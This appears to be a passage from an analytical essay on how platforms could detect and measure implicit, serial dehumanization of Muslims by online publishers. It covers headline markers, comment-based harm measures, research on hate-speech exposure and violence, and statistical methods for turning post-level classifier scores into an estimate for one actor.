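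Some of the failures came from the platforms' rules. When the researchers tested the reporting tools, both platforms allowed statements such as "Islam is a disease" and calls to "exterminate" Islam, presumably because they attacked a religion rather than its followers. But in the threads, commenters who called Islam a cancer went on to propose treatments, which always meant restricting, deporting or killing Muslims. Facebook also kept up a comment that called for the beheading of all "paedophile" Muslims. Its rules protected religious groups but not criminals within them, and the researchers suspect that the word "paedophile" was enough to exempt the comment. The comment appeared under a story about a murder that had nothing to do with child abuse, and commenters on these pages often used the word for Muslims in general. A reviewer would have needed to see the rest of the page to know that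 the comment meant all Muslims.

### Headlines without the words

All five publishers except BareNakedIslam avoided explicit dehumanizing terms for Muslims in their headlines. In the September sample from Jihad Watch, 21 of the 34 headlines contained no dehumanizing descriptor, verb or coded term (a phrase like "no-go zone" that points to a theory of invasion without stating it). One of the 21 quoted a Muslim leader as saying that people who don't like Muslims can leave France. That article drew some of the most Twitter comments in the sample, and these compared Muslims to cancer, snakes, weeds and rats. The Facebook pages that shared it had 366,844 followers in total. This is an upper limit on its audience there, because followers don't see everything a page posts and may follow several of the pages.

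Abdalla and colleagues call such headlines "value-neutral", which is too generous. The quotation is a provocation, and the editor chose it from everything that Muslims said in France that week. It is neutral only in that a search for offensive words finds nothing in it. The researchers also read only the busiest comment threads, so we know about the comments on only some of the 21 headlines.

Even so, the finding answers their second question fairly well. A few clear cases are enough to show that explicit dehumanization can appear underneath a headline with no explicit words, and they found several. For example, one of Jihad Watch's top performers on Facebook was a story about a German spa that banned very tight bikinis in an area with many Muslim residents. It drew comparisons to cockroaches and a call for ethnic cleansing.

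BareNakedIslam had the most explicit headlines and among the fewest comments. The researchers suggest that a slur in the headline may leave readers with nothing to add, or that the platforms' ranking software played a part. The publisher may also have had fewer readers. Whatever the reason, a system that judged harm by the comments alone would rate the most openly dehumanizing of the five publishers as one of the mildest.

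### The markers, and how a program might compute them

The researchers end with a list of markers a platform could look for in an actor's output. They applied the list by hand and suggested that software might later do so at scale. Current language models could do most of the steps, but several markers are ambiguous in ways that a better model won't fix.

The site's stated ideology is the simplest marker. A program could compare a site's "about" and FAQ pages with a list of known narratives, such as the claim that all members of a religion are following one plan. Jihad Watch and BareNakedIslam state their ideology openly. Creeping Sharia did so only indirectly, through menu entries such as a list of "Muslim enclaves in America", and the anonymous network didn't at all. A site without a statement should therefore count as unknown on this marker, because otherwise the most candid publishers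 will get the worst scores.

A second sign is a religion treated as a person. One of Jihad Watch's explanatory pages describes Islam as "permanently hostile", though only people can be hostile. A program could find every sentence in which the religion is the subject and check whether the verb or adjective requires a mind or a body. "Teaches" and "forbids" are normal for any religion, while "infiltrates" and "breeds" aren't. The program could then replace "Islam" with "Muslims" and run a post-level classifier on both versions. "Islam is wrong about interest on loans" remains an ordinary disagreement after the swap, but "Islam is a disease" becomes a sentence that Facebook's rules clearly forbid. An angry former believer could also write "Islam is a disease" and mean the doctrine, so the result is only a reason to read more of the author's posts.

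The researchers listed the nouns and verbs the headlines used for people and their actions. The subjects in Jihad Watch's headlines included a software engineer, a professor, a judge, migrants and members of Congress, nearly all identified as Muslim whether or not it mattered to the story. The verbs were mostly ones like "stabs", "beheads", "threatens" and "files complaint". Such headlines essentialize a group, treating its members as sharing one fixed nature. Mendelsohn and colleagues say their own measures of dehumanization leave out essentialism, so this marker would add to them.

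A program can extract the subject and verb of each headline easily enough, and similar counts already work on large collections. *A linguistic analysis of dehumanization toward substance use* applied Mendelsohn's four measures to three decades of news articles. The trouble is that violent verbs partly reflect violent events. A more useful number would be the labeling gap, the difference between two shares:

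labeling gap = (share of stories about the group's members whose headline names the group) − (share of stories about other people whose headline names theirs)

The gap is near zero for a newspaper that writes "man stabs neighbor" whatever the man's religion, and near one for a site that writes "Muslim stabs neighbor" when he is Muslim and "man" otherwise. The researchers couldn't have computed this gap from their samples, which contain only headlines about Muslims and Islam.

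The researchers also checked whether each headline offered evidence for an extreme-right narrative. The idea of Muslims as violent and barbaric dominated at every publisher except BareNakedIslam, where demographic invasion came first. To automate this check, a program needs a list of narratives and a way to match headlines to them. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) describes a similar system for news websites, which groups articles into narratives and detects each site's stance. It also reports that reliable and mixed-reliability sites do the most to set the stories that other sites cover. A hostile publisher can probably find most of its evidence in the ordinary press, so the program should look at which stories the publisher selects and how it frames them.

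Some evidence suggests that true stories do serve this purpose. *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2025) looked for articles from reliable outlets that the same users tended to share alongside articles from unreliable ones. It used software to extract the narratives in these articles and in other articles from the same reliable outlets. As expected, narratives found in misinformation were significantly more common in the co-shared articles. Co-sharing helps with the proof marker because it may provide information that an article's text does not. However, it measures how sharers use an article, and the newspaper that published it may have had no such purpose.

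Baiting is harder to define. The researchers use the word for headlines written to anger the publisher's own side, such as those showing the authorities as weak or complicit. A particularly effective kind quoted Muslims saying about others what the audience already thought about Muslims. When a headline described a preacher as "extremely offended" by how British women dress, commenters replied that Muslims offended them. *Misinfo Reaction Frames* (2021) collected annotators' reactions to news headlines, including how likely they were to read or share them. A model trained on such data could predict which headlines will provoke. But hired annotators are poor substitutes for people who have read a site daily for years, and most of the baits in the study of the five publishers work only on those readers.

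### What the comments can tell a platform

The remaining marker is a pattern of hate speech in the comments. A program would run a post-level classifier on each thread and compute the share of comments flagged. This is easy to do, and the classifier is more likely to catch hate in the comments than in the headlines because the comments are often explicit. The Advocacy Network's submission treats a pattern of hate across a high proportion of one website's links as a "primary sign" that the site is engaged in dehumanization.

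Data from ordinary news sites cast doubt on that. *Measuring and Characterizing Hate Speech on News Websites* (Zannettou, ElSherief and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 125 million comments on 412,000 articles from 2016 to 2018. The hateful share of comments was 15.3% at both Infowars, a conspiracy site, and the *Times of Israel*, 12.5% at Politico, 3.9% at the *Guardian* and 0.9% at the *New York Times*. Any threshold low enough to flag Infowars would also have flagged the *Times of Israel*, where some of the hate may well have been aimed at the publication's own community.

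The differences depend partly on things other than the publisher's headlines. Zannettou and colleagues suggest that the *New York Times* either attracts few hateful commenters or moderates strictly. Hateful comments jumped around divisive events such as the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville. They also rose after someone posted an article on Reddit or 4chan's politics board, where users sometimes organize attacks. A group that disliked a local paper could fill its comment threads with abuse and make the paper look like a hate site.

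These figures are rough because, in a hand-labeled test of 100 comments, the classifier found only about half of the hateful ones, and about three in ten of the comments it flagged were not hateful. It also looked for hate of any kind, whereas Abdalla and colleagues were interested in hate toward the group in the story. Counting only comments that dehumanize that group would make the marker much more specific. Some of the contrast between mild headlines and harsh threads also reflects how people comment on news in general. *Breaking the News* (2015) reports that negative comments outnumbered the rest whatever the tone of the headline, and that neutral headlines had the highest share of them, at 76.55%, though most negative comments are far from dehumanizing.

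### Ten headlines about an invented minority

Suppose a page posts the ten headlines below over two weeks. The Tarvians are an invented minority, and each headline reports something a newspaper could print.

| Headline | Person from the group does harm | Narrative it could support | Bait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarvian man admits punching station guard | yes | crime | no |
| Tarvian landlord ignored fire warnings, inspectors say | yes | crime | no |
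| Tarvian doctor forged patient records, tribunal finds | yes | crime | no |
| Two Tarvians stole school minibus, police say | yes | crime | no |
| Tarvian driver was on phone before crash, court hears | yes | crime | no |
| Births to Tarvian mothers rise for third year | no | takeover | no |
| Tarvian family of nine moves into new council house | no | takeover | yes |
| Tarvian student sues school over uniform rule | no | takeover | yes |
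| School renames spring fair after Tarvian parents complain | no | takeover | yes |
| Tarvian councillor: "We are here to stay" | no | takeover | yes |

A post-level classifier should pass all ten headlines, and so should a human reviewer who sees them one at a time. Checked against the markers, none of the headlines has an explicit term, but all ten name the group, and the people in them range from a doctor to a student. Five show a Tarvian doing harm, four are plausible bait, and all ten could support one of two narratives. After two weeks of these headlines, a reader could conclude that Tarvians of every sort are either dishonest or taking over.

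Suppose the town's newspaper prints the same ten headlines in the same two weeks, among 390 others about roadworks, football and crimes by other people. If a program collects only the headlines about Tarvians, as the researchers did for Muslims, the page and the newspaper get identical scores on every headline marker. But those ten stories make up only 2.5% of the newspaper's 400 headlines, compared with 83% of the page's if it posted twelve headlines in all. The labeling gap might separate them as well, provided the newspaper also mentions where other offenders come from. If it doesn't, it has a milder form of the same fault.

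The proof column is the least reliable. The headline about births could come from a statistics office, and it supports a takeover narrative only for readers who already believe it. A model asked whether a headline could serve as evidence for a hostile story will answer yes for nearly any bad news about a group, and for some good news. So the column is informative only if the model answers yes much less often for ordinary coverage of the same group.

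### Whether the study shows that harm is predictable

Abdalla and colleagues did not test their claim about predicting aggregate harm. A test would take publishers that were not used to find the markers, score them on one period's headlines, and compare the scores with harm measured in a later period. The researchers read headlines and comments from the same weeks, fitted no model, and drew the markers from the same five publishers the markers are supposed to describe. They also did not measure total harm and had only examples of comments.

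The data suggest that prediction from a small sample would be difficult. The share of headlines without dehumanizing wording varied significantly from sample to sample. Even if a site's habits never changed, finding no such wording in 21 of 34 headlines would be compatible with a true share of about 45% to 78%. A platform would need several hundred headlines to get a reasonably stable estimate for one publisher.

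The study can't show how often the markers would flag the wrong publisher, because it included no ordinary news outlets. All five publishers were hostile, and the researchers knew this from the start. The study also provides little information about recall. Even if someone turned the markers into a fixed rule and it caught five out of five new hostile publishers, its true recall could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.

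The researchers read only the five busiest threads out of 34 headlines on each platform. This sample is small and probably unusually angry, because posts that make people angry tend to get more interactions. The researchers also describe a "correlation" between dehumanizing language, extremist ideology and threats of violence, but they calculated no coefficient and only observed that all three appeared in the same threads. *Assessing Violence Risk among Far-Right Extremists* found demonizing, dehumanizing and derogatory language in every far-right dataset it examined, so a platform probably can't use the presence of such language to identify which of these communities is likely to turn violent.

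The hardest question to settle is whether the articles changed commenters' views, because commenters choose what to follow. Someone who joins an anti-Muslim page may have held the same views for years and only found a place to express them. The researchers believe that a steady flow of articles "primed" these audiences, but they did not follow any reader over time, as experiments on repeated exposure can. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023), by two Meta researchers, studied six cases in which the company removed known members of banned hate organizations from Facebook. On average, the remaining audience then viewed and produced less hateful content, which suggests that followers weren't going to write the same things regardless. Still, their opinions may not have changed at all, since people with less to reply to write fewer replies.

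A score based on comments is also available only after people have responded to a post. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey, makes the same criticism of harm measures that rely on past moderation, which "lack predictive capabilities" because platforms usually act some time after an account has done the damage. Comments are somewhat better because they appear within hours, and last month's threads may well be a decent guide to next month's, though nobody seems to have checked this for publishers like these five. For now, the markers are reasonable guesses about what to measure, made by researchers who read the material closely.

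### From markers to a legal complaint

Nobody appears to have repeated the study with other publishers or with a comparison group. So far it has mainly influenced advocacy. In February 2021, before the paper came out, the Australian Muslim Advocacy Network asked the Australian government to make serial dehumanization a civil offense. It also proposed the markers, now called "predictors", as an industry standard for judging an actor over time. Risius and colleagues also made serial dehumanization a criterion in a proposed scale of extremism.

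In its submission, the network accepts that platforms "may rightly question" how to tell a news story from part of a concerted campaign. It recommends looking at context such as the speaker's influence, the forum and the audience's responses. It also says that a lack of comments doesn't mean that no dehumanization took place in readers' minds. That is quite possibly true, and it would account for BareNakedIslam. But it means that comments can count against a publisher and never in its favor, so a wrongly accused publisher could not cite its calm threads as a defense.

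In June 2022 the network filed a complaint in Queensland against Twitter (now X) over links to a blog it called far-right and anti-Muslim. Shepparton News reported that it submitted 29 tweets along with 390 comments and quote tweets, so most of the evidence was other people's replies. Among other things, the network wants X to acknowledge publicly that an account can dehumanize people over time through disinformation, and to remove accounts that run such campaigns. In *Australian Muslim Advocacy Network Ltd v Twitter Australia Holdings Pty Limited* (2024), the tribunal decided only that it had the power to hear the case. It left the question of whether X had broken the law to a later hearing.

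## Deciding what harm to measure and how it adds up

Abdalla and colleagues used hostile comments as their evidence of harm. A platform could also count broken rules, changes in readers' opinions, fear in the targeted group, or attacks on the street. Testing whether samples of borderline posts predict aggregate harm requires choosing one of these measures, and each is hard to use for a different reason.

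| Harm | How someone could observe it | How well it traces to one actor |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break a rule | Moderation records | Completely |
| Hostile replies | A classifier run on each thread, within hours | Partly, since outsiders can flood a thread |
| Changed attitudes in the audience | Experiments or repeated surveys | Well in an experiment, poorly otherwise |
| Fear or withdrawal in the targeted group | Surveys of its members | Poorly |
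| Offline violence | Police records, which miss many attacks | Almost never |

A platform can defend a count of rule-breaking posts post by post. But a page that publishes only true stories about crime would score zero, so the count is useless as a target for a model meant to find harm the rules miss. Hostile replies are the most practical substitute, though they have the weaknesses already described for ordinary news sites.

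Changed attitudes are the harm closest to what a hostile publisher is trying to achieve. A platform could measure them for a single actor by hiding the actor's posts from a random tenth of its followers for six months, then surveying all the followers. This would be expensive, and the platform would be deliberately showing the other nine tenths material it suspects is harmful.

Fear is easier to ask about but harder to trace to a particular page, because members of the targeted group may never see the page and only meet people who read it. Withdrawal is even harder to trace, because someone who stops posting usually leaves no record of why. Surveys can also miss it. *Hate speech and hate-based harassment in online games*, a 2025 survey of young players, found essentially no relation between how much hate-based harassment players had witnessed and whether they withdrew in response (a correlation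 of −0.05). But these players were bystanders, many of them presumably not members of the targeted group, and the sample probably excluded anyone who had already quit gaming.

### A simple sum

Once a platform has chosen a harm, it can write an actor's total as a sum over its posts:

aggregate harm = sum over all posts of (people reached × effect per view)

The effect per view is how much seeing the post changes the chosen harm, on average, compared with not seeing it. If the harm is a worse opinion of a group, the effect might be a fraction of a point on a survey scale.

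In an invented example, one post calls a group vermin and has an effect of 10 per view. 1,000 people see it before the platform removes it, so it contributes 10,000 to total harm. Another actor publishes 300 permitted posts, each with an effect of 1 per view, and 20,000 people see each one. Together they contribute 6,000,000, or 600 times as much. The permitted posts would still do more harm in total even if each view had only a five-thousandth of the effect of a view of the vermin post.

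The comparison slightly understates the harm of the vermin post, which reached only 1,000 people partly because the platform removed it. If it had stayed up and reached 20,000, it would have contributed 200,000, which is still a thirtieth of the other total. The result would not hold if true crime headlines don't change anyone's opinion, because then it makes no difference how many people see them.

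The sum also assumes that every view counts the same, which is almost certainly wrong. The 6,000,000 views give the same total whether six million people each saw one headline or 20,000 people saw all 300.

Later headlines may add less and less for the 20,000 loyal followers. Suppose each post has 98% of the effect of the one before it. Then 300 posts have about the same effect on a reader as 50 posts at full strength, and the total falls from 6,000,000 to about 1,000,000. Followers also choose what they follow. If nine in ten already believed everything the page implies and can't be moved further, the total falls to about 100,000. If the vermin post's readers were similar people, its total would also fall by nine-tenths, so the permitted posts would still be about a hundred times as harmful.

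Repetition can also make later posts more harmful than earlier ones. Someone who reads a single headline about a Tarvian landlord learns something about one landlord, but someone who has already seen fifty such headlines has a pattern to fit him into. This effect is quite plausible for implicit dehumanization. Followers who already believe the message may also be the closest to acting on it, in which case a small effect on them matters more than a large effect on someone indifferent.

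The sum also leaves out anything else that people read. In Quiamzade and Lalot's Swiss experiment, the disgust score for the animal wording fell from 4.8 to 3.3 on a seven-point scale after people read a single text defending the beggars. The other two versions scored about 2.6, and the remaining gap was only marginally significant. A year of headlines may have much less effect on people who also get ordinary news about the group.

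### Vaccine stories on Facebook

The closest real test of this arithmetic is a study of vaccine headlines that Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published in *Science* in 2024. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes the method. The researchers showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each one changed their intention to get vaccinated. Other participants rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The one quality that reliably predicted the effect was how strongly the headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health.

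With these ratings and language software, the researchers estimated how each of the 13,206 vaccine links widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021 affected vaccination intentions. They then combined each estimate with the number of users who had seen the link. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. Flagged links did more damage per view, but CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts* reports that they lowered vaccination intentions by only 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered intentions by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

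One *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article reported that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media probably never opened it.

The estimate seems to come from roughly adding up the effects of individual views. Spreading 0.05 points for each of Facebook's roughly 233 million US users over 8.7 million views gives about 1.3 points per view, close to the 1.5 points by which false claims lowered intentions in the experiment. If the researchers added views this way, a user who saw ten frightening headlines counts as ten times as persuaded as a user who saw one, which probably overstates the effect.

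Other experiments have found weaker effects. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which one piece of true or false information did not significantly change people's willingness to get a COVID vaccine. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes from several such experiments that the average effect on intentions is small. This evidence casts doubt on the absolute numbers, including an exploratory estimate that up to 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated. It matters less for the comparison, because the ratio would still be 46 if every effect were a fifth as large.

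Applying that ratio to dehumanization is risky. In early 2021 the vaccines were new and many people had not made up their minds, whereas most adults have had years to form a view of Muslims or immigrants. Vaccination is also a single decision that a survey can ask about directly. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment on dehumanizing headlines, so we don't know whether viewing one has a tenth of the effect of viewing a post that calls people vermin, a thousandth, or none.

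The vaccine result also raises a problem for scoring actors. Websites with low credibility ratings received only 5.1% of the views, and several of the most damaging links came from mainstream outlets. A platform that ranked publishers purely by reach times effect would probably put large newspapers at the top and a page like Creeping Sharia, whose posts drew few comments, far down the list. The sum estimates how much damage a body of material does, but not whether the publisher intended the damage or whether the material was also informative.

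### What exposure to hate speech does

More research exists on openly hateful material. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 55 studies published between 1996 and 2021 and combines the results as standardized differences (*d*), the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. People exposed to hate in experiments had more negative attitudes toward the targeted group, with a *d* of 0.41. At that size, the average exposed person is more negative than about 66% of unexposed people. But the estimate comes from only eight results, and its confidence interval runs from 0.005 to 0.82, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate.

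| Outcome | Effect size (*d*) | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes toward the group | 0.41 | 8 experimental results |
| Negative stereotypes | 0.28 (interval includes zero) | 9 experimental results |
| Trust between groups | −0.31 | 2 experimental results |
| Depressive symptoms | 1.11 | 2 experimental results |
| More hate in online comments | 0.51 | 2 results |
| Life satisfaction | −0.19 | 3 correlational results |
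| Offline violent behavior | 0.47 | 2 correlational results |

Exposure did not increase support for hateful content or for political violence. The largest effect, on depressive symptoms, is based on two results, so it could easily shrink with more research. The comment result gives some support for using hostile replies as a measure, since it suggests that hateful material prompts more hate. These findings all concern speech that attacks or disparages a group. A true headline about one man's arrest is a much milder stimulus, so a team that used 0.41 in the formula for such headlines would badly overestimate the harm.

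For a publisher with several posts a day, the effect of repeated exposure matters most. The leading theory is desensitization, in which people who frequently see hate speech stop being shocked by it, begin to regard it as normal, and then think less of its targets.

Recent evidence for this is mixed, and the 2025 survey of gamers found nearly the opposite. Young players who had witnessed more hate-based harassment rated hate speech as slightly more dangerous (a correlation of 0.15) and were more likely to report it or call out the speaker. They were also more likely to be toxic in return. The setting may explain some of the difference, because people who witness a live attack on another player can see a victim, which headline readers usually can't.

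In *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms*, Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues (2023) scanned the brains of 30 Polish adults. Half read derogatory online comments about Arab and Muslim migrants, and the other half read complaints about unrelated topics. Everyone then read short stories about Poles and Arabs, some of whom were in pain. In those who had read the hateful comments, a region associated with taking another person's perspective responded less to the pain of both Poles and Arabs. This fits a general numbing better than dehumanization of Arabs specifically, which should have weakened only the response to Arabs. With 15 people per group, the result is only suggestive.

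Two Polish survey projects tested the theory outside the laboratory. The first, *Media of Contempt* (Soral, Liu and Bilewicz, 2020), asked 1,060 adults where they got their news, then asked 628 of them about Muslims six months later. Frequent social media users were more prejudiced than people who relied on traditional media, and they thought anti-Muslim hate speech was more socially acceptable. The time lag slightly strengthens the case that social media use increased prejudice, but people who were already hostile to Muslims may have preferred social media from the start.

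Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018), in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, had proposed the mechanism two years earlier, using national surveys of 1,007 and 682 people and an experiment with 76. In the first survey, according to Pacific Standard's *How Hate Speech Boosts Bigotry and Intolerance*, people reported how often they encountered hate speech against Muslims or gay people and then rated how offensive they found six examples. Lower sensitivity helped explain the link between frequent exposure and prejudice, but the same pattern would appear if prejudiced people sought out hate speech and didn't mind it. Only the experiment can separate the two explanations, and if its 76 participants were split evenly, it could reliably detect only fairly large effects, of about 0.65 standard deviations or more.

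Desensitization would complicate the formula, because the harm of one post would depend on how many others the reader had seen, including posts by other publishers. A platform could still estimate the total harm of the hostile posts its users see, but it would have trouble dividing that total among the actors responsible.

### From online hate to attacks

Offline violence is the harm that people fear most, and the evidence linking it to online speech is inconsistent. Madriaza and colleagues found that exposed people were more likely to report or show violent behavior, but this finding rests on two correlational results. They found no direct effect of exposure on hate crimes.

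*Offline events and online hate* (Lupu, Sear and colleagues, 2023) cites six earlier studies in which spikes in online hate predicted spikes in violent hate crime. The posts may not have caused the crimes, though, because one news event could set off both. Lupu and colleagues ran a classifier on 59 million posts from 1,150 online hate communities between June 2019 and December 2020, and found that online hate rose after major news events. After police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man, racist posts in these communities rose by 250% within weeks. Hate speech about gender identity and sexual orientation rose by 75% and antisemitic posts by 40%, though neither had an obvious connection to the killing. When the United States assassinated the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, hate speech about religion rose by 90%.

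Tracing attacks to a single page would be even harder. Suppose a region records an average of 20 hate crimes a month. Chance will move that number up or down by four or five. A page that caused one extra attack every month would do terrible damage, but detecting the increase would take decades of records. An attacker's reading history may sometimes point to a particular publisher, which can matter a great deal in court, but such cases are too rare to train or test a model on.

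### Whether dehumanization leads to violence

Most arguments for acting on dehumanizing speech assume that it makes violence easier. In the standard account, people hold back from hurting other human beings, and denying a group's humanity removes that restraint. Psychologists disagree about how much of this is true, and the answer affects how much harm a platform should assign to a post.

Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, looked for the pattern in Nazi propaganda. They extracted the passages about Jews, about 57,000 words, from 140 translated pieces published between 1927 and 1945. They then counted words of experience, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", which attribute feelings to someone, and words of agency, such as "plan" and "think", which attribute thought and intention. As the standard account predicts, the share of experience words in the passages about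 Jews declined up to July 1941, which they take as the start of the Holocaust. The share rose over the same period in passages from the same propaganda that weren't about Jews.

After July 1941 the passages contained more words about agency, such as "plans", and more words about malice, such as "evil" and "sadistic". The propagandists increasingly described Jews as cunning enemies, which attributes a mind to them. The researchers call this demonization and suggest that it helped killers justify what they were doing.

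The study had enough text to analyze for only 58 of the 210 months, and 81% of the months before the Holocaust were missing, compared with 44% of those after it began. One person selected all the passages. The decline in experience words was small, roughly two-thirds of a word per hundred over almost fourteen years. Even a clear trend would show only that the language changed before the killing began, since the study did not follow the people who read the propaganda.

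Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, argue that the standard account, in which dehumanization leads to violence, applies to only some violence. Instrumental violence is a means to another goal, as when a robber shoots someone for money. In moral violence, the attacker thinks the victim deserves to suffer, which makes sense only if the victim can think, feel and understand the punishment. Across five experiments, seeing victims as less than fully human increased support for instrumental violence but not moral violence. Holzmeister and colleagues successfully replicated the work in 2024.

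Critics led by Fincher objected that the experiments tested too narrow a form of dehumanization. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham answered in *Reply to Fincher et al* (2018) that the critics had not disputed the findings, and that a precise definition was an advantage. The objection still has some force for propaganda. A speaker can deny that a group has moral decency while crediting it with plenty of intelligence, as the later Nazi material did. A measure that checks only whether a speaker denies a group's thoughts and feelings would not count this as dehumanization.

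Harriet Over, a psychologist at the University of York, goes further, arguing that animal slurs may be no more than a vivid way to express hatred. *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) sets out her view before trying to answer it. Propagandists, she argues, also call their victims criminals and traitors, which only humans can be. They humiliate their victims, which would be pointless if they thought the victims couldn't feel humiliation. They also compare their own side to things that aren't human. A Nazi children's book that portrayed Jews as poisonous mushrooms also described good people as good mushrooms.

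Enock and Over (2023), in *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability*, tested the effect of such slurs on 208 British adults, using two invented political parties. Participants read quotes from voters who disliked each party. For one party, seven of the ten quotes included a word such as "rats" or "cockroaches". Participants then rated their support for measures against each party, such as dissolving it or restricting its funding. Average support for these measures was 58 out of 100 for the party described with slurs and 47 for the other (*d* = 0.52).

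The slurs made the party's members seem to have worse traits of every kind, including human ones such as arrogance and corruption, but didn't make participants think that the members lacked uniquely human traits. The worsening of the members' perceived traits explained about half of the variation in the extra hostility, while how human they seemed explained almost none. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*, a set of six preregistered studies, reached a similar conclusion about the punishments people choose for others. But petitions and funding limits are much less severe than killing, and voters dislike political parties for many reasons that don't apply to ethnic groups.

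Landry and colleagues' 2025 paper is the strongest reply so far. They combined 120 existing results covering 128,022 people and surveyed 3,773 more in four conflicts, including those between Russia and Ukraine and between Israelis and Palestinians. Earlier studies had often measured dislike by asking how warmly people felt toward a group, which could miss intense hatred. The new surveys measured dislike in more ways, and dehumanization still had a particularly strong link to support for violence, separate from that of dislike. Many people meant the dehumanization literally. In a final experiment with 753 Americans, dehumanization increased support for violence. Vaes, Dapor and colleagues add in *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (2026) that people also dehumanize groups they don't dislike, such as sexualized women, and can see someone as human and less than human at once.

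Some dehumanization may come after the violence. *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* discusses the work of the sociologist Aliza Luft, who argues from cases such as Rwanda that killers sometimes adopt dehumanizing language to ease their guilt. Where that happens, the speech is a sign that violence is under way. A platform would still want to detect it, but the formula should not count the earlier attacks as effects of the speech.

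The dispute affects how large an effect per view a platform should assume for the page of crime headlines. If Over is right, a steady supply of stories about criminals could have much the same effect as the word "vermin", because both make the group seem vicious. A platform would then do better to measure how much antipathy a post creates than whether it denies anyone's humanity. If Landry and colleagues are right, explicit comparisons do additional harm, and a platform should assume a smaller effect for headlines without them. But their 2025 studies deliberately covered only blatant dehumanization, and they measured support for violence, not attacks.

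## Combining post scores into an estimate for one actor

Platforms' software mostly scores single posts, whatever harm it is meant to measure. A platform can turn these into an actor-level score by running a post-level classifier on everything the actor published and counting the flags. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) shows that a plain count is rarely an unbiased estimate of the true number. Classifiers also flag harmless posts, so an actor who posts a lot collects many flags without doing anything wrong.

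A better method, which statisticians first developed for medical tests, estimates what share of a collection has some property, such as the share of an actor's posts that are dehumanizing, without having to identify which items have it. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), the plan for a competition on this task, calls it quantification and treats it as separate from classification, because a classifier that sorts single items well can still miscount when a collection differs from its training data. One actor's posts nearly always differ from the mix of posts used to train the classifier.

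### Choosing the posts

Before combining scores, a team has to decide which accounts to treat as one actor. If one person runs five pages, they count as one actor, and scoring them separately leaves fewer posts for each estimate. The anonymous news sites in Abdalla and colleagues' study apparently had a single creator, so they would also count as one actor. Pooling unrelated accounts by mistake blames someone for another person's posts, so a team should look for evidence of common control, such as shared administrators, and not rely on similar content.

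The time window depends on how often the actor posts. Jihad Watch published six or seven articles a day, so 400 of them cover about two months. A blog with one post a week takes nearly eight years to reach 400, and its author's views may change in that time.

The team takes all posts in the window or a random sample of them. If it takes only flagged posts, it measures the classifier's precision and learns little about the actor. If it takes only the most popular posts, it gets an unusually angry sample, which was a problem with the comment threads under the five anti-Muslim publishers. The sample should include posts that moderators have already removed, or an actor will look less harmful after every removal. It should also include posts on unrelated subjects, because they distinguish a town newspaper from a page that reports only on one minority.

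### Correcting the count for known errors

Call the true share of dehumanizing posts p, the classifier's recall t and its false-positive rate f. The classifier flags a fraction t of the dehumanizing posts and a fraction f of the others, so the share of all posts that it flags, q, is

q = pt + (1 − p)f

This is the same as q = f + p(t − f), and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

The formula subtracts the flags that a completely harmless actor would collect, then scales up the rest to allow for missed posts. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) gave this adjustment for estimating how common a disease is. People who work with text classifiers call the same formula "adjusted classify and count", as in *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Quantification* (2019).

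In an invented example, a classifier has a recall of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and two actors have 400 posts each. One is a political commentator, 2% of whose posts are dehumanizing. The classifier should flag 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.1% of the commentator's posts, or about 24, and about 20 of those are false alarms. The other is a campaigner, 30% of whose posts are dehumanizing. The same calculation gives 21.5%, or about 86 flags. Putting 0.215 into the formula gives (0.215 − 0.05) / 0.55 = 0.30, which matches the campaigner's actual share of dehumanizing posts.

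Actual counts vary by chance, and the standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies as a result. It is the square root of q(1 − q)/n, divided by t − f, where n is the number of posts. The standard error is about 0.02 for the commentator and 0.04 for the campaigner. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the two actors are easy to tell apart.

The formula can also give an impossible negative estimate. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that this happens when the flagged share is below the false-positive rate. For the commentator, the estimate would be negative if the classifier flagged fewer than 20 posts, which would happen about 15% of the time. Setting negative estimates to zero is reasonable for one actor, but doing so for thousands of actors raises the average estimate.

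A worse problem arises when t is close to f, because the formula divides by the difference between them, which is then almost zero. This is likely for the year of crime headlines. If a classifier flags 10% of implicitly dehumanizing headlines and 5% of ordinary ones, the standard error for 400 posts is about 0.25, so an estimate of 0.30 is compatible with a true value anywhere from zero to nearly 0.80. There may also be no flags to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated checker with a recall of about 20% that flagged nothing in one batch. According to the same study, a team must measure the error rates on the same unit it counts. For example, a recall measured on whole articles can't be used to correct a count of headlines.

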